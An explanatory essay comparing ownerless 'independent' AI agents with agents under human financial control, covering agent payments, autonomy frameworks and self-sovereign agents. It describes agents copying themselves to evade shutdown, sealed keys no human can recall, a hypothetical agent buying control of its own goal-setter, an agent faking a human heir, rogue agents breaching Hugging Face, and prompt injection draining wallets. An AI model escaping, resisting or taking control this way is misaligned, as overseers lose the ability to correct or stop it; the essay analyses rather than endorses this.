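# Independent AI agents or agents under human control: two designs for an agent economy

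## What an agent economy is, and the two designs

An agent economy is a set of markets in which AI agents buy, sell and make contracts with one another and with people. An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it largely by itself. It plans the steps, searches the web, runs code, fills in forms and, increasingly, pays for things. MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* gives an example from Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab. A 70-year-old woman in rural India tells her agent she wants to attend a festival in a nearby city. The agent buys her train ticket, negotiates a rate at a hotel near a health clinic and arranges meals that suit her pre-diabetes, dealing with other agents along the way.

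Researchers disagree about where ordinary software ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if it could make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user, break a broad objective into smaller ones, handle instructions that leave the details open, and change something outside the conversation. A chatbot that only recommends hotels fails the last of these requirements.

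An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal sets the agent's goals and limits and grants it limited authority, which is called delegation. A traveller who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $5,000 has delegated the authority to spend that money on the holiday and nothing else. The agent may pass on part of this authority, for instance to a second agent that handles only hotels. The two designs for an agent economy differ on whether an agent needs a principal at all.

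### How an agent comes to spend money

The familiar way is to let the agent use a card or account that a person has already opened. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, works this way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent pays without access to the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. The system replaces the card number with a stand-in code called a payment token. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. For now, only subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan in the United States can use the wallet, and some retailers bar AI agents from their sites.

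Agents may not always need a user's approval for every purchase. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that the approval requirement should be removed, because an agent that needs it is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Even without that requirement, the money would still belong to the cardholder.

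Writers on agent economies usually use "wallet" to mean a set of cryptographic keys that control funds on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, so ChatGPT Wallet is not a wallet in their sense. Anyone who can use the keys can spend the money, without needing an account in a verified person's name, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. Because no bank checks the user's identity, software can operate such a wallet as easily as a person can.

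A developer usually puts stablecoins into the agent's wallet, and the agent spends them as it works without anyone approving each purchase. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to hold its value steady, typically at one US dollar. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, likens this arrangement to an allowance.

Most of the payments that outsiders can observe use a protocol called x402, which Hodge (2026) describes in *Who's Actually Paying?*. The agent requests something, such as market data, from a web server. The server returns the code 402, "Payment Required", with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called the facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

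Cards are an expensive way to make very small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the payment company Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a five-cent purchase, that fee is about six times the price.

But a bare key gives its holder power over everything in the wallet, which *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls a poor fit for autonomous agents. Prompt injection makes the problem worse. An attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. If the agent holds an unrestricted key, a single planted instruction can make it send away its whole balance. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for overseeing agents, lists both prompt injection and hard-to-undo actions, such as financial transfers, among the main risks of agents in live use.

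A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and releases funds by fixed rules. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) describes one agent hiring another to run a computation. The hiring agent deposits the payment in the contract, and the other agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work. The contract checks the proof and releases the money, so the agents don't need to trust each other or go to court.

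The other is the trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a computer's processor whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. An outsider can still verify which program is running inside, which *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes as the technology's defining capability. If a program creates a wallet key inside such a region and never lets it out, nobody else holds the key, not even the developer who deployed the program. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) studied agents that hold their own keys in this way in *Trustless Autonomy*. Unless the developer built in a way to regain access, no human can spend from the wallet or reclaim what is in it.

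### How much agents pay, and for whom

By mid-2025, Base, a blockchain incubated by the crypto exchange Coinbase, had processed about 1,500 x402 payments. By the third quarter of 2026 the total had passed 138 million, according to figures from the analytics company Chainalysis that Grigera Naón reports. More than 87% of these payments were for less than ten cents. In a 30-day sample from the summer of 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments worth $639,049 in total, an average of about five and a half cents.

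Much of this activity is not ordinary trade. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. About 21% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, which might mean deliberate inflation or just a company's internal bookkeeping. The researchers could show only $187,861 reaching a service they could name. Their upper bound, the value they could not prove to be manufactured, was $20.3 million, less than half the total. Inflating the count is cheap because the facilitator, not the payer, covers the network fee.

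It is also unclear whether an agent made a given payment, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge, who works at the blockchain-intelligence company TRM Labs, started from $52.7 million in payments across three blockchains since May 2025. Filtering out self-payments and other suspicious patterns left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. The test treats a wallet that keeps paying one fixed price as a script, so it will miss agents that rely on a single service. It also leaves out anything that agents buy by card. The payment system clearly works, but the sums that agents demonstrably move through it are small for an economy.

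Nearly all agents now in use have a human or corporate principal. Qu and colleagues describe the normal case, in which a user launches the agent and specifies its goals, and a human operator supplies the computing and tools it needs to keep running. Xu, who wants to change this, also writes that every action of today's agents ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys.

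The products in Staufer and colleagues' index fit the description too, although an index of popular, ready-to-use products would probably miss an occasional independent agent. Payment data provide similar evidence. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests that developers keep topping them up. Nobody has taken a census of agents, so "nearly all" is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, not a measured share.

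### The two designs

Xu's February 2026 proposal would remove the principal, so AI agents would act in the economy on their own behalf, with no human owner. Xu defines the agent economy as one in which agents have "independent economic agency", meaning that they own assets, make binding agreements, and bear their own costs and gains.

Part of the case for this is that a single agent might make millions of deals a day, each worth a fraction of a cent, and no person could negotiate or approve them. The other part is Xu's argument that as long as agents depend on human intermediaries, "they remain tools rather than participants". Blockchains could remove that dependence because a person or an agent can generate a pair of keys and start trading without identity papers. Xu uses them as the base for an architecture that runs from hardware up to collective governance.

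A month later, *AESP* (Wang, 2026) took what it calls the opposite stance. The Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP) is open-source software that sits between an agent and the keys that sign its payments. Its governing rule is that agents should be "economically capable but never economically sovereign". Agents trade at machine speed within limits that a human sets, and the human keeps final authority over the money. When a proposed payment breaks a limit, the software sends it to the human's device for a decision.

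In Wang's view, a person who has to approve every small payment gains little by delegating, but an agent that can empty a wallet by itself is an unacceptable liability. Wang therefore proposes adjustable autonomy, which a principal can increase or reduce by changing the settings.

Both designs run on wallets and smart contracts, and under both an agent may make thousands of payments without anyone watching. Xu's paper also restrains agents, through emergency pauses that designated safety bodies could trigger if an agent behaves dangerously, kill-switches for critical infrastructure and, in the early years, liability for the human sponsor who created or runs the agent. Xu admits that sponsor liability is in tension with the rest of the design, since a sponsor who pays for an agent's mistakes will want to control it tightly.

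The two designs differ mainly in how they treat an agent that has done nothing wrong. Wang's design lets the principal freeze it at any time and for any reason. In Xu's design the agent has no owner, so nobody has that right through ownership.

### A translation agent with $500

Imagine an agent that sells translations. It holds $500 in a wallet, takes jobs from customers online and buys the computing it runs on. A customer pays $3 for the translation of a lease, the agent spends 40 cents on computing, and the remaining $2.60 goes into the wallet. All of this is the same under both designs.

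Suppose first that the agent works under human sovereignty, and that its principal is a small translation company. Customers choose the texts, but the company decides which languages to offer and which computing suppliers to use, and the agent must ask before paying more than $20. The $500 belongs to the company, which bears the loss if the agent wastes it. Wang's protocol reflects this ownership by deriving the agent's keys from a master key that the human principal holds. The company can also freeze the agent at any time, even if business is good.

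In the independent design, no company runs the agent. Somebody still had to choose translation as the agent's work because, as Xu grants, a machine's goals have to come from outside. After the launch, only its customers tell it what to do. The $500 sits in a wallet whose key only the agent can use. Profits stay there, and if the balance runs out, the agent can no longer buy computing and stops. The agent "owns" the $500 in the sense that it controls the money, not in the legal sense, since software has no legal status of its own.

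Switching off this second agent is harder, though not always impossible. Qu and colleagues note that if it runs on one rented server, the hosting company can shut it down however much money it has. But $500 is enough to rent another server, and a capable agent might copy itself there. Qu and colleagues call a system a "self-sovereign agent" if it pays for its own operation, adapts as conditions change and can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) describe a similar capacity, "agentic sovereignty", in which the agent persists and keeps control of its resources and no one can override it. Xu's design does not require the translation agent to have this capacity. If the agent did have it, and its key sat in sealed hardware, the developer who launched it could neither recall it nor recover the $500, and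 halting its payments would be one of the few remaining ways to control it.

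## What makes an AI agent economically independent

The two translation agents did the same work for the same customers. They differed in who could spend the $500, who could stop them, and what would happen if the people behind them lost interest. Either might pass for "autonomous", because the word covers at least five things:

- setting the goals, and the limits within which the agent pursues them
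- carrying out the work
- controlling the keys to the money
- owning the proceeds in law
- being able to continue if the owner withdraws

Control and ownership of money can be separate in ordinary life too. A thief with a copied key controls someone else's money, and a child with a trust fund has no control over their own. Hu and Rong draw on a distinction between authority and control that Stephen Krasner, a scholar of international relations, made about states. Authority is a recognised right to do something, whereas control can rest on force or technical means alone. A wallet key gives control but cannot confer legal ownership, which is a form of authority.

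Some formal models already separate several of the five. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent by its identifier, the keys it controls, its declared capabilities, the AI model it runs on and its level of autonomy, which can be assistive, semi-automatic or automatic. Permissions are defined separately. For each transaction, a rule returns "allow" or "deny" depending on the state of the blockchain at that moment. A spending limit or an expiry date can therefore block a payment that the agent has the key to sign, and even a fully automatic agent could be prevented from spending anything.

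Earning money doesn't require owning it either. *Dr. AGENTONOMICS* (2026) credits an AI agent with "an economic existence of its own", yet its life cycle for the agent includes stages called "own" and "transfer", in which the agent is the property. Similarly, a racehorse wins prize money that goes to its owner. *The algorithmic principal*, a study of a blockchain agent called Luna, concludes that Luna functions as an economic principal because it deploys capital, commissions work from humans and contracts with other AI systems. But a purchasing manager also hires people and spends millions on an employer's behalf. To know whether Luna is independent, one would have to know who chose its goals and who could take its capital away.

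### Agency and autonomy

Donnat (2026), in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, separates the setting of goals from the carrying out of work. Agency, in Donnat's usage, is the principal's capacity to set goals and define boundaries. Autonomy is the degree of independence with which the agent performs the operational functions that serve those goals. (Xu's "independent economic agency" is a different notion, since it does not depend on who sets the goals.)

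The principal exercises agency by setting a direction and defining boundaries. The direction influences which options the agent chooses, while the boundaries change which options it has. The choice of AI model determines what the agent is capable of, its accounts and tools determine what it can do in practice, and the authorisation rules determine what it is allowed to do. The translation agent's model might be able to reason about share trading, but the agent cannot trade without a brokerage account, and even with one it would still need permission.

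Donnat allows for principals that aren't human. Several parties can share the role, as when one company selects the AI system and another sets its goal. An AI system can also take over part of the role. If the translation agent could raise its own $20 spending limit, it would have some agency as well as autonomy. A vague goal can have a similar effect. An agent told to "make money" and free to plan as it likes will choose its own trade and customers, which is much of what setting a goal normally involves. Donnat's framework helps identify such cases but doesn't set a cutoff between independent agents and those under human control.

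Autonomy divides into eight functions, and an agent can have a lot of autonomy in one and little in another. The table illustrates each function with the translation agent.

| Function | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: selecting information | Reads only the files a person supplies | Searches the web for customers and reference texts |
| Modelling: interpreting information | Waits for a person to confirm what a message means | Infers from a late reply that a customer may not pay |
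| Planning: devising steps towards a goal | Follows a written procedure | Works out its own plan for winning legal clients |
| Decision-making: resolving trade-offs | Asks a person whether speed or cost matters more | Pays for faster computing to meet a deadline |
| Execution: acting on the world | Drafts an invoice for a person to send | Sends invoices and pays suppliers |
| Orchestration: directing other agents | Works as a single instance | Creates a sub-agent for each language |
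| Memory: keeping information between sessions | Starts afresh with every job | Decides what to record and when to look it up |
| Learning: changing its own methods | Improves only when a person installs an update | Revises its methods as earnings rise or fall |

### What a single autonomy score hides

Autonomy is usually measured on a single scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and ranks agents on five levels according to the role left for the user. The paper varies the level while keeping the agent's capabilities fixed, to show that autonomy is a design choice and not a by-product of ability. The scale works well enough for measuring how much a user has to do.

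Other scales measure several things at once. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reproduces one that runs from a system that can perform a single automated task to one that can perform all tasks "without oversight or control". Breadth of ability and lack of supervision increase together on this scale, although a system can have either without the other.

Donnat objects that agents with the same total can carry very different risks, and two of the paper's examples illustrate this. In one, a financial startup deploys an agent to trade shares. The agent reads market data, news and social media, forms its own view of the market and devises its own strategies, so it rates high on perception, modelling and planning. It rates moderate on decision-making, execution and memory. It cannot create sub-agents and its model does not change with experience, so it rates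 low on orchestration and learning. The firm sets its position limits and has given it access only to share-trading platforms, so it could not carry out a strategy involving derivatives even if it devised one.

In the other example, a listed company gives an agent a profit target and high autonomy in planning, orchestration, execution and learning. The agent creates many sub-agents and earns more than the company expected. It uses the revenue to get a loan and buys a majority stake in the company. It then controls the body that sets its goals, so it has agency as well as the autonomy it started with.

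Donnat assigns no numbers to the ratings. If a high rating counted as two points, a moderate one as one and a low one as zero, the trading agent would score 9 out of 16. The accumulating agent would get 8 points from its four high ratings, but Donnat doesn't specify its other four. If one of those were moderate and three were low, the two agents would tie.

A real agent of the second kind would probably score higher than 9, since it could hardly run a growing business with so little freedom to gather information and make decisions. A total might well rank the two agents correctly, then, but it still wouldn't show what to restrict. Donnat proposes limiting access to credit and shares for any agent that can create sub-agents, which would interrupt the sequence near its start and leave the agent's other freedoms alone.

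The takeover story is a stress test, not a forecast. It assumes that the agent can own shares and sign binding contracts, that nothing limits its access to computing and credit, and that no disclosure rule alerts anyone before it gains control. Donnat calls this configuration deliberately extreme, but the comparison with the trading agent doesn't require the story to be likely. How independent an agent becomes depends on which functions it performs freely and on what the surrounding economy lets it do, neither of which can be seen from a total.

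### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that combines AI with blockchain technology, lists among the field's misconceptions the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that it does, because a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and "survive" by itself.

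1. "Autonomous" has two meanings here. AI researchers mean that a system acts on its own perception, learning and experience instead of following pre-programmed rules, which the survey calls intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers mean that a program resists tampering, censorship and shutdown, which the survey calls execution autonomy.
2. A wallet does not make an agent more intelligent.
3. A wallet does not make an agent harder to manipulate or shut down, because whoever administers its server can still switch it off.
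4. So a wallet by itself gives an agent neither kind of autonomy. It gives automation, meaning that the agent can pay without a person approving each payment.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Having its own money would let an agent pay for a better model, but so would a company card.

A wallet can help an agent resist shutdown, but it is not enough by itself. People can stop an agent by turning it off or by ceasing to pay for it. Cutting a sponsor's budget does not stop an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs and keeps the money in a wallet no one else can open. Hu and Rong (2026) make this point about agents that pay for their own computing in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*.

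The first premise is the weak point, because independence has more than two meanings. Xu writes mainly about agents that own things, make contracts and bear their own gains and losses, and an agent could do all of that without being clever or hard to switch off. A wallet helps here. If the translation agent has only its $500 to cover its running costs, it bears its own losses in a practical sense. Allen and colleagues therefore refute the sales claim, but not Xu's narrower point that keys let software trade without a bank account. Xu moves too quickly, though, from that point to "genuine agent autonomy". Doing without a bank removes one dependence on people, but the agent may still rely on them for its server, its goals and any standing in court.

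Allen and colleagues add that automated payment doesn't need a blockchain, since software can also use conventional payment systems. They do see an advantage in blockchains, which can process an agent's transactions the same way as a person's. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the blockchain's own rules. But agents mostly hold stablecoins, and they point out that the two large issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. A translation agent whose funds were all frozen this way would still have sole control of its key but couldn't spend anything.

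### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues set the bar much higher than owning a wallet. Their self-sovereign agent sustains itself, and plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces, without continuing human participation. It must have four properties:

- operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with services without real-time human oversight
- resource autonomy: it obtains, manages and spends enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed human sponsor
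- persistence: no single party can, in practice, shut it down
- adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as conditions change

One account describes four levels leading to full economic independence. At Level 1, the agent carries out long tasks with tools, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and computing and can stop it at any time by ending the process or withdrawing its credentials. At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds and expects to earn enough to cover its running costs, but its host can still stop it. Level 3 adds persistence. At Level 4, the only level that meets the full definition, the agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and deploy them.

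The ladder is open to Donnat's objection to autonomy scores, because an agent need not acquire the properties in this order. A wealthy sponsor could pay to keep an agent running in a way that no single party could interrupt. That agent would have Level 3's persistence without Level 2's self-funding. An agent that rewrites its own methods may still depend on its owner's money. The levels are one plausible route to self-sovereignty, but the four properties describe a particular agent better than its level does.

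The list does not include goal-setting. To keep the risk analysis tractable, Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue objectives their developer chose, such as earning steady revenue, and that do not rewrite those objectives. In Donnat's terms, an agent could therefore reach Level 4 with a great deal of autonomy but no agency. Other writers use "self-sovereign agent" to mean something stronger. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes such an agent as "its own principal", which holds property and names its own heirs. A claim that self-sovereign agents are close is therefore hard to assess without knowing which definition the speaker is using.

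Legal ownership is not one of the four properties either. An agent could have all four even if the money in its wallet legally belonged to someone else. If a legislature gave agents the right to own property, an agent running on a single company server would still be just as easy to switch off.

An agent can disobey its instructions without being independent. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a commentary on the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, calls those agents rogue but not truly sovereign, since they took no steps to survive a shutdown. They acted outside their instructions but depended entirely on computers that other people ran. Conversely, a self-sovereign agent might do exactly what its developer intended for years.

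### Four hard cases

An agent is economically independent in any useful sense only if nobody else can spend its money. Level 2 does not require this, because it concerns only where the agent's money comes from and whether the agent can spend it. Suppose that the translation agent runs its own business, pays for its server from its wallet and never consults the company that launched it, but the company keeps a copy of the wallet's key. The agent appears to reach Level 2 because it controls funds and covers its costs, yet the company could empty the wallet at any time.

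Outsiders would struggle to check this, because as long as the spare key stays in the safe, the agent's payment record looks exactly like that of an agent with no spare. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes a technical set-up intended to prove that one agent, TEE_HEE, had sole control of its account on the social network X. The agent could also send and receive cryptocurrency. Humans still built the system and its security checkpoints, so the proof concerns who holds the credentials now, not who shaped the agent. Allen and colleagues note that all sealed hardware also relies on the assumption that its maker did not keep a copy of the private key.

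Even if the maker is honest and nobody can extract the translation agent's key, the company can still stop the agent by cancelling the server, which it rents in its own name. Allen and colleagues distinguish three guarantees that a secure computer might offer: confidentiality (outsiders cannot see inside), integrity (the program runs unaltered) and availability (it stays running). Sealed hardware provides confidentiality and integrity but not availability. If the company cancels the server, it still cannot get at the money, and unless someone arranged for the key to survive, the $500 may be lost to everybody.

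If only the agent controls the key to its funds, shutting it down could destroy the balance. The company running a badly behaved agent would hardly hesitate to shut it down if $500 were at stake, but might keep it running to avoid losing $5 million. Financial and operational independence are separate, but a large enough balance can give an agent some protection from its owner even though it has no execution autonomy.

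If an agent keeps its earnings up to $500 and passes the surplus to the company, this allowance is less generous than it looks, because the company can change the limit whenever it likes. Qu and colleagues describe a related scheme, in which an agent keeps a private wallet and, once the balance passes a threshold, transfers part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier than fully independent ones, because developers want to be paid.

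An agent's economic independence depends most on who can change the cap. If the company can lower it to zero, the company still sets the agent's limits, and the agent can keep savings only with the company's permission. The same $500 rule could instead be written into a smart contract. As Hu and Rong explain in *Sovereign Agents*, nobody can change such a contract after its release, including its author, unless the author built in a way to do so. Under a fixed rule, the company would receive the same payments in an ordinary month as under a rule it could change, but it would collect them much as a shareholder collects a dividend, with no power to take the rest.

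The last case needs no technical change. The agent's owner, a sole trader, dies, and the only copy of the wallet key other than the agent's is lost. Nothing on the blockchain shows whether an inactive owner has died. Customers keep sending leases and the agent keeps translating them. The owner's heirs may have a will and a court order, but they don't have the key. Hu and Fangting observe that if ownership consists of holding a key, it lasts only as long as the keyholder does. An agent can also be left without an owner if the owner loses the key, or if the owner is an online collective whose members have stopped voting.

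*Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a work of speculative design, a method that invents an object from a possible future to expose problems early. It presents a fictional technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain, dated 2035, under which every agent on the blockchain must have a human owner and a designated heir. Hu and Fangting consider three fates for an orphaned agent: someone can terminate it, if that is still possible, society can let it go free, or another person can inherit it. They choose inheritance. After proof of the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

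They then tested their own proposal by playing both attacker and defender, with help from language models. This showed several ways the rule could fail, but not how likely they are. Forged proof of death would let a thief take over a living person's agents. Automatic transfer on death would give whoever stood to inherit the agents a motive for murder. An agent might also hire people to pass identity checks for it, present the resulting false identity as its human heir, and so gain control of itself. They also concede that compliance would be voluntary, since an agent's developer could ignore the standard.

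The woman's death makes the agent more independent only by removing the one person who could have stopped it or spent its money. The agent gains no new ability, key or legal right. If her credit card paid for the server, the agent stops when the bank closes the account, but if the agent pays for the server from its own earnings, it may run for years.

Its goals are harder to classify. Hu and Fangting argue that without an owner to notice and correct changes, the agent's behaviour will drift until the original objective no longer describes it, and that the agent then "develops purposes of its own". Drift is plausible, but it doesn't show that the agent has chosen a goal, since its behaviour could change just because some habits earn more. In Donnat's terms, perhaps no one has the job of setting the direction.

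A living owner can be as unable to control an agent as a dead one. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong give the example of Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that was not an AI. It kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison. They distinguish an accountability gap, in which nobody can find a responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, in which the responsible person is known but cannot change the system. The dead trader leaves both gaps, while a developer who released the translation agent with a sealed key and no way to stop it would leave only the incapacitation gap.

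The table compares these cases with Donnat's trading agent and Qu and colleagues' Level 4 agent. Its entries are based on current law, under which software cannot own anything, and on the assumption that the agent with a spare key and the agent with a cap both pay for their own servers.

| Case | Who sets goals and limits | Who carries out the work | Who can spend the money | Who owns the proceeds in law | Does it continue if the owner withdraws? |
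|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent (Donnat) | The firm | The agent, within position limits | The agent within limits, and the firm | The firm | No, it needs the firm's accounts |
| Owner holds a spare key | The company | The agent | The agent and the company | The company | Yes, while it earns enough and nobody uses the spare key |
| Key sealed, server rented by the company | The company | The agent | The agent alone | The company, which cannot reach the money | No, it stops when the rent stops |
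| Earnings under a changeable cap | The company | The agent | The agent up to the cap, the company above it | The company | Yes, while the cap leaves enough to cover its costs |
| Owner dead, her key lost | Nobody now; her instructions remain | The agent | The agent alone | Probably her estate | Yes, if it pays for its own server |
| Level 4 agent (Qu and colleagues) | The developer, before launch | The agent | The agent, and the developer if they share a wallet | Not the agent; perhaps the developer | Yes |

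## From agents that serve an owner to agents that own assets

Computer scientists were designing markets for programs long before language models existed. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, called such a market an agoric system, after the agora, the marketplace of a Greek city. In one version, the owners of storage space and processor time charge programs for using them. Each program passes its costs on to the program or person using it, perhaps with a royalty for its author, and the person at the end of the chain pays for everything. Programs can then use prices to make decisions that a central scheduler would otherwise have to make. For example, a program can decide whether to store a result or recalculate it later by comparing the rent on the memory with the price of the processing.

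Miller and Drexler imagined programs hiring people and even buying new hardware as an investment. They wanted programs to hold resources because this would help coordinate large computer systems, and they saw no moral argument for the "freedom, dignity, and autonomy of simple programs".

### Agents that trade for an owner

In 2020, Minarsch, Hosseini and colleagues at Fetch.ai, a company in Cambridge, England, brought trading software to blockchains in *Autonomous Economic Agents as a Second Layer Technology for Blockchains*. A smart contract does nothing until someone calls it, so it can't search for business. People also find blockchains confusing, and a single mistake can cost them everything in their wallet. An Autonomous Economic Agent would address both problems by searching, negotiating and submitting transactions for its user.

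Developers assemble such an agent from parts:

- Connections link it to outside services, such as a website or a blockchain.
- Protocols fix which messages agents can exchange and which replies are valid. In a negotiation, one agent calls for proposals, the other makes an offer or declines, and both must accept before they trade.
- Skills contain the agent's business abilities, which can range from a simple rule to a machine-learning model. Part of a skill responds to incoming messages, and another part acts on a schedule, for example by searching for trading partners every few minutes.
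- The Decision Maker holds the goals and preferences that the user specified. It is the only component with access to the wallet.

A skill can therefore negotiate a sale but can't complete it. It proposes the transaction to the Decision Maker, which signs or rejects it. Other agents can't communicate with the Decision Maker directly. This separation is useful because an agent may run several skills that compete for the same money, and outside developers may have written some of them. But the Decision Maker is also software, so no person has to approve each trade.

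Minarsch and colleagues tested the framework in a trading competition. Each agent started with some money, a stock of several goods and a formula for its owner's preferences, and tried to raise its score by trading:

score = money + s₁ ln(x₁) + s₂ ln(x₂) + … + sₙ ln(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the number of units of the first good that the agent holds, and s₁ is the weight its owner gives to that good. Each agent's weights add up to one, and running out of a good brings a large penalty. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. If a good has a weight of 0.5, a second unit adds 0.35 to the score, but a fifth adds 0.11. An agent with five units and an agent with one can both gain if the first sells a unit to the second at a price between the values they place on it. A smart contract then checks both signatures and both agents' holdings, and swaps the goods and money in one step,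 so neither side can take the other's part of the trade without giving its own.

The researchers ran the competition 103 times with ten agents. Five followed a baseline strategy, offering to trade at prices that would leave them no worse off, so they profited only from other agents' proposals. The other five used past acceptances and refusals to estimate which prices would be accepted. The baseline agents made about 21 trades each in at most five minutes. On average they started 0.51 points below the score they would have had if everyone had traded at market-clearing prices, and finished 8.25 points above it.

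The second figure is hard to interpret. Payments only move money between agents, and at market-clearing prices the goods already go to the agents that value them most, so the ten agents together should not beat that benchmark. Either the other five agents did much worse than the benchmark, or the benchmark was not the best total available. The runs show that simple agents can complete many trades without supervision, but not that agents trade better than people, since no people took part, or that an agent can work out what a real owner wants.

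Wang lists this framework beside Xu's agent economy in a review of earlier work, but it is a precedent only for agents with wallets and a great deal of operational autonomy, not for agents without owners. Minarsch and colleagues define their agents as operating "on an owner's behalf". The owner may interfere very little but still chooses the goals, and the agent works to enrich the owner.

Fetch.ai's later design also kept a person in charge. *Fetch.ai* (Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues, 2025) describes how users tell a language model, ASI:One, what they want, and it then finds and directs other agents. This design addresses people's inability to spell out all their preferences, a problem that the competition had avoided by giving each agent a formula. A traveller going from London to Delhi would not think to mention that saving £10 doesn't justify a nine-hour stopover in Moscow, but a language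 model could probably infer it.

Each agent in this architecture has its own wallet and pays a fee to appear in a public registry called the Almanac. The fee makes it expensive to create large numbers of fake agents. In the main worked example, a user wants to send a fragile parcel from Cambridge to London by 5 p.m. ASI:One finds a packaging service and asks the user to approve its price of 7 FET, Fetch.ai's digital token. A logistics agent then holds an auction among courier agents without human involvement. It checks the signatures on their bids and has another agent assess the couriers' reviews. The user approves the winning bid of 25 FET, and a smart contract holds the money until the parcel arrives.

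### One job through Xu's five layers

Xu goes further by removing the owner. Xu's proposed architecture has five layers: hardware and energy, identity, tools, settlement and collective governance. To see what each layer contributes, suppose that a property firm's agent hires the independent translation agent to translate a lease for $3.

The identity layer comes first, because the property firm's agent has to find a translator and decide whether to trust it. The translation agent has issued itself a decentralised identifier, a record that contains its public keys and an address where others can reach it. No government or company had to approve this. Others can also use the identifier to look up the agent's reputation. Xu would calculate reputation separately for each type of work, so that a good record in reviewing code would not help an agent win translation jobs.

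The two agents agree on a price, and the property firm's agent deposits $3 in a smart contract. This deposit belongs to the settlement layer. The translation agent's wallet is also a smart contract and can enforce a daily spending limit or reserve a fixed share of income for computing.

Next, the translation agent needs 40 cents' worth of computing. In the hardware and energy layer, processor owners advertise their machines and prices on a blockchain, and agents bid for time. A machine with a trusted execution environment can also produce evidence that the agent's program ran unaltered. Xu proposes that agents buy electricity in a similar way.

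While translating, the agent looks up a legal term in a glossary. It reaches the glossary through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. The tools layer stores such files under a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If someone alters the glossary, the code no longer matches, and the agent can reject the file.

The agent then submits the translation with whatever proof of completion the contract requires, and the contract pays it $3. The result of the job also affects the agent's reputation.

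Collective governance plays a secondary role. Agents would set common rules, such as what counts as proof, through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote on a blockchain. The DAO's treasury could pay for shared infrastructure and insure members against failures.

### Whether agents need to own what they spend

Xu argues for removing the owner because human intermediaries work too slowly and keep agents as mere tools, while blockchains offer open entry, automatic settlement and very small payments. Xu concludes that agents should stop relying on financial and legal institutions built for people, a change the paper calls "decoupling".

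The point about speed is convincing. A person who took ten seconds to approve each contract would need about 347 eight-hour working days to approve a million contracts, which at $0.001 each would be worth $1,000 in total.

This is a good reason to automate approval, but it doesn't affect who should own the $1,000, because a million contracts take just as long to sign whether the money belongs to the agent or to a company. Wang's software approves routine payments automatically while a human keeps control of the money. High-frequency trading firms also let algorithms choose the size and timing of their orders, and nobody thinks the algorithms have to own the shares.

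Xu also expects sponsors who are liable for their agents to control them tightly, which would limit what the agents can achieve. That is plausible, but some of those limits would prevent losses, and Xu doesn't estimate whether the business they block is worth more than the harm they prevent.

Whether dependent agents are only tools depends partly on how "tool" is defined. A shop assistant uses the employer's till and sells the employer's goods, yet takes part in the economy. Xu would need to explain why it is better for agents to be participants than tools, and the paper's reasons are mostly about speed and scale.

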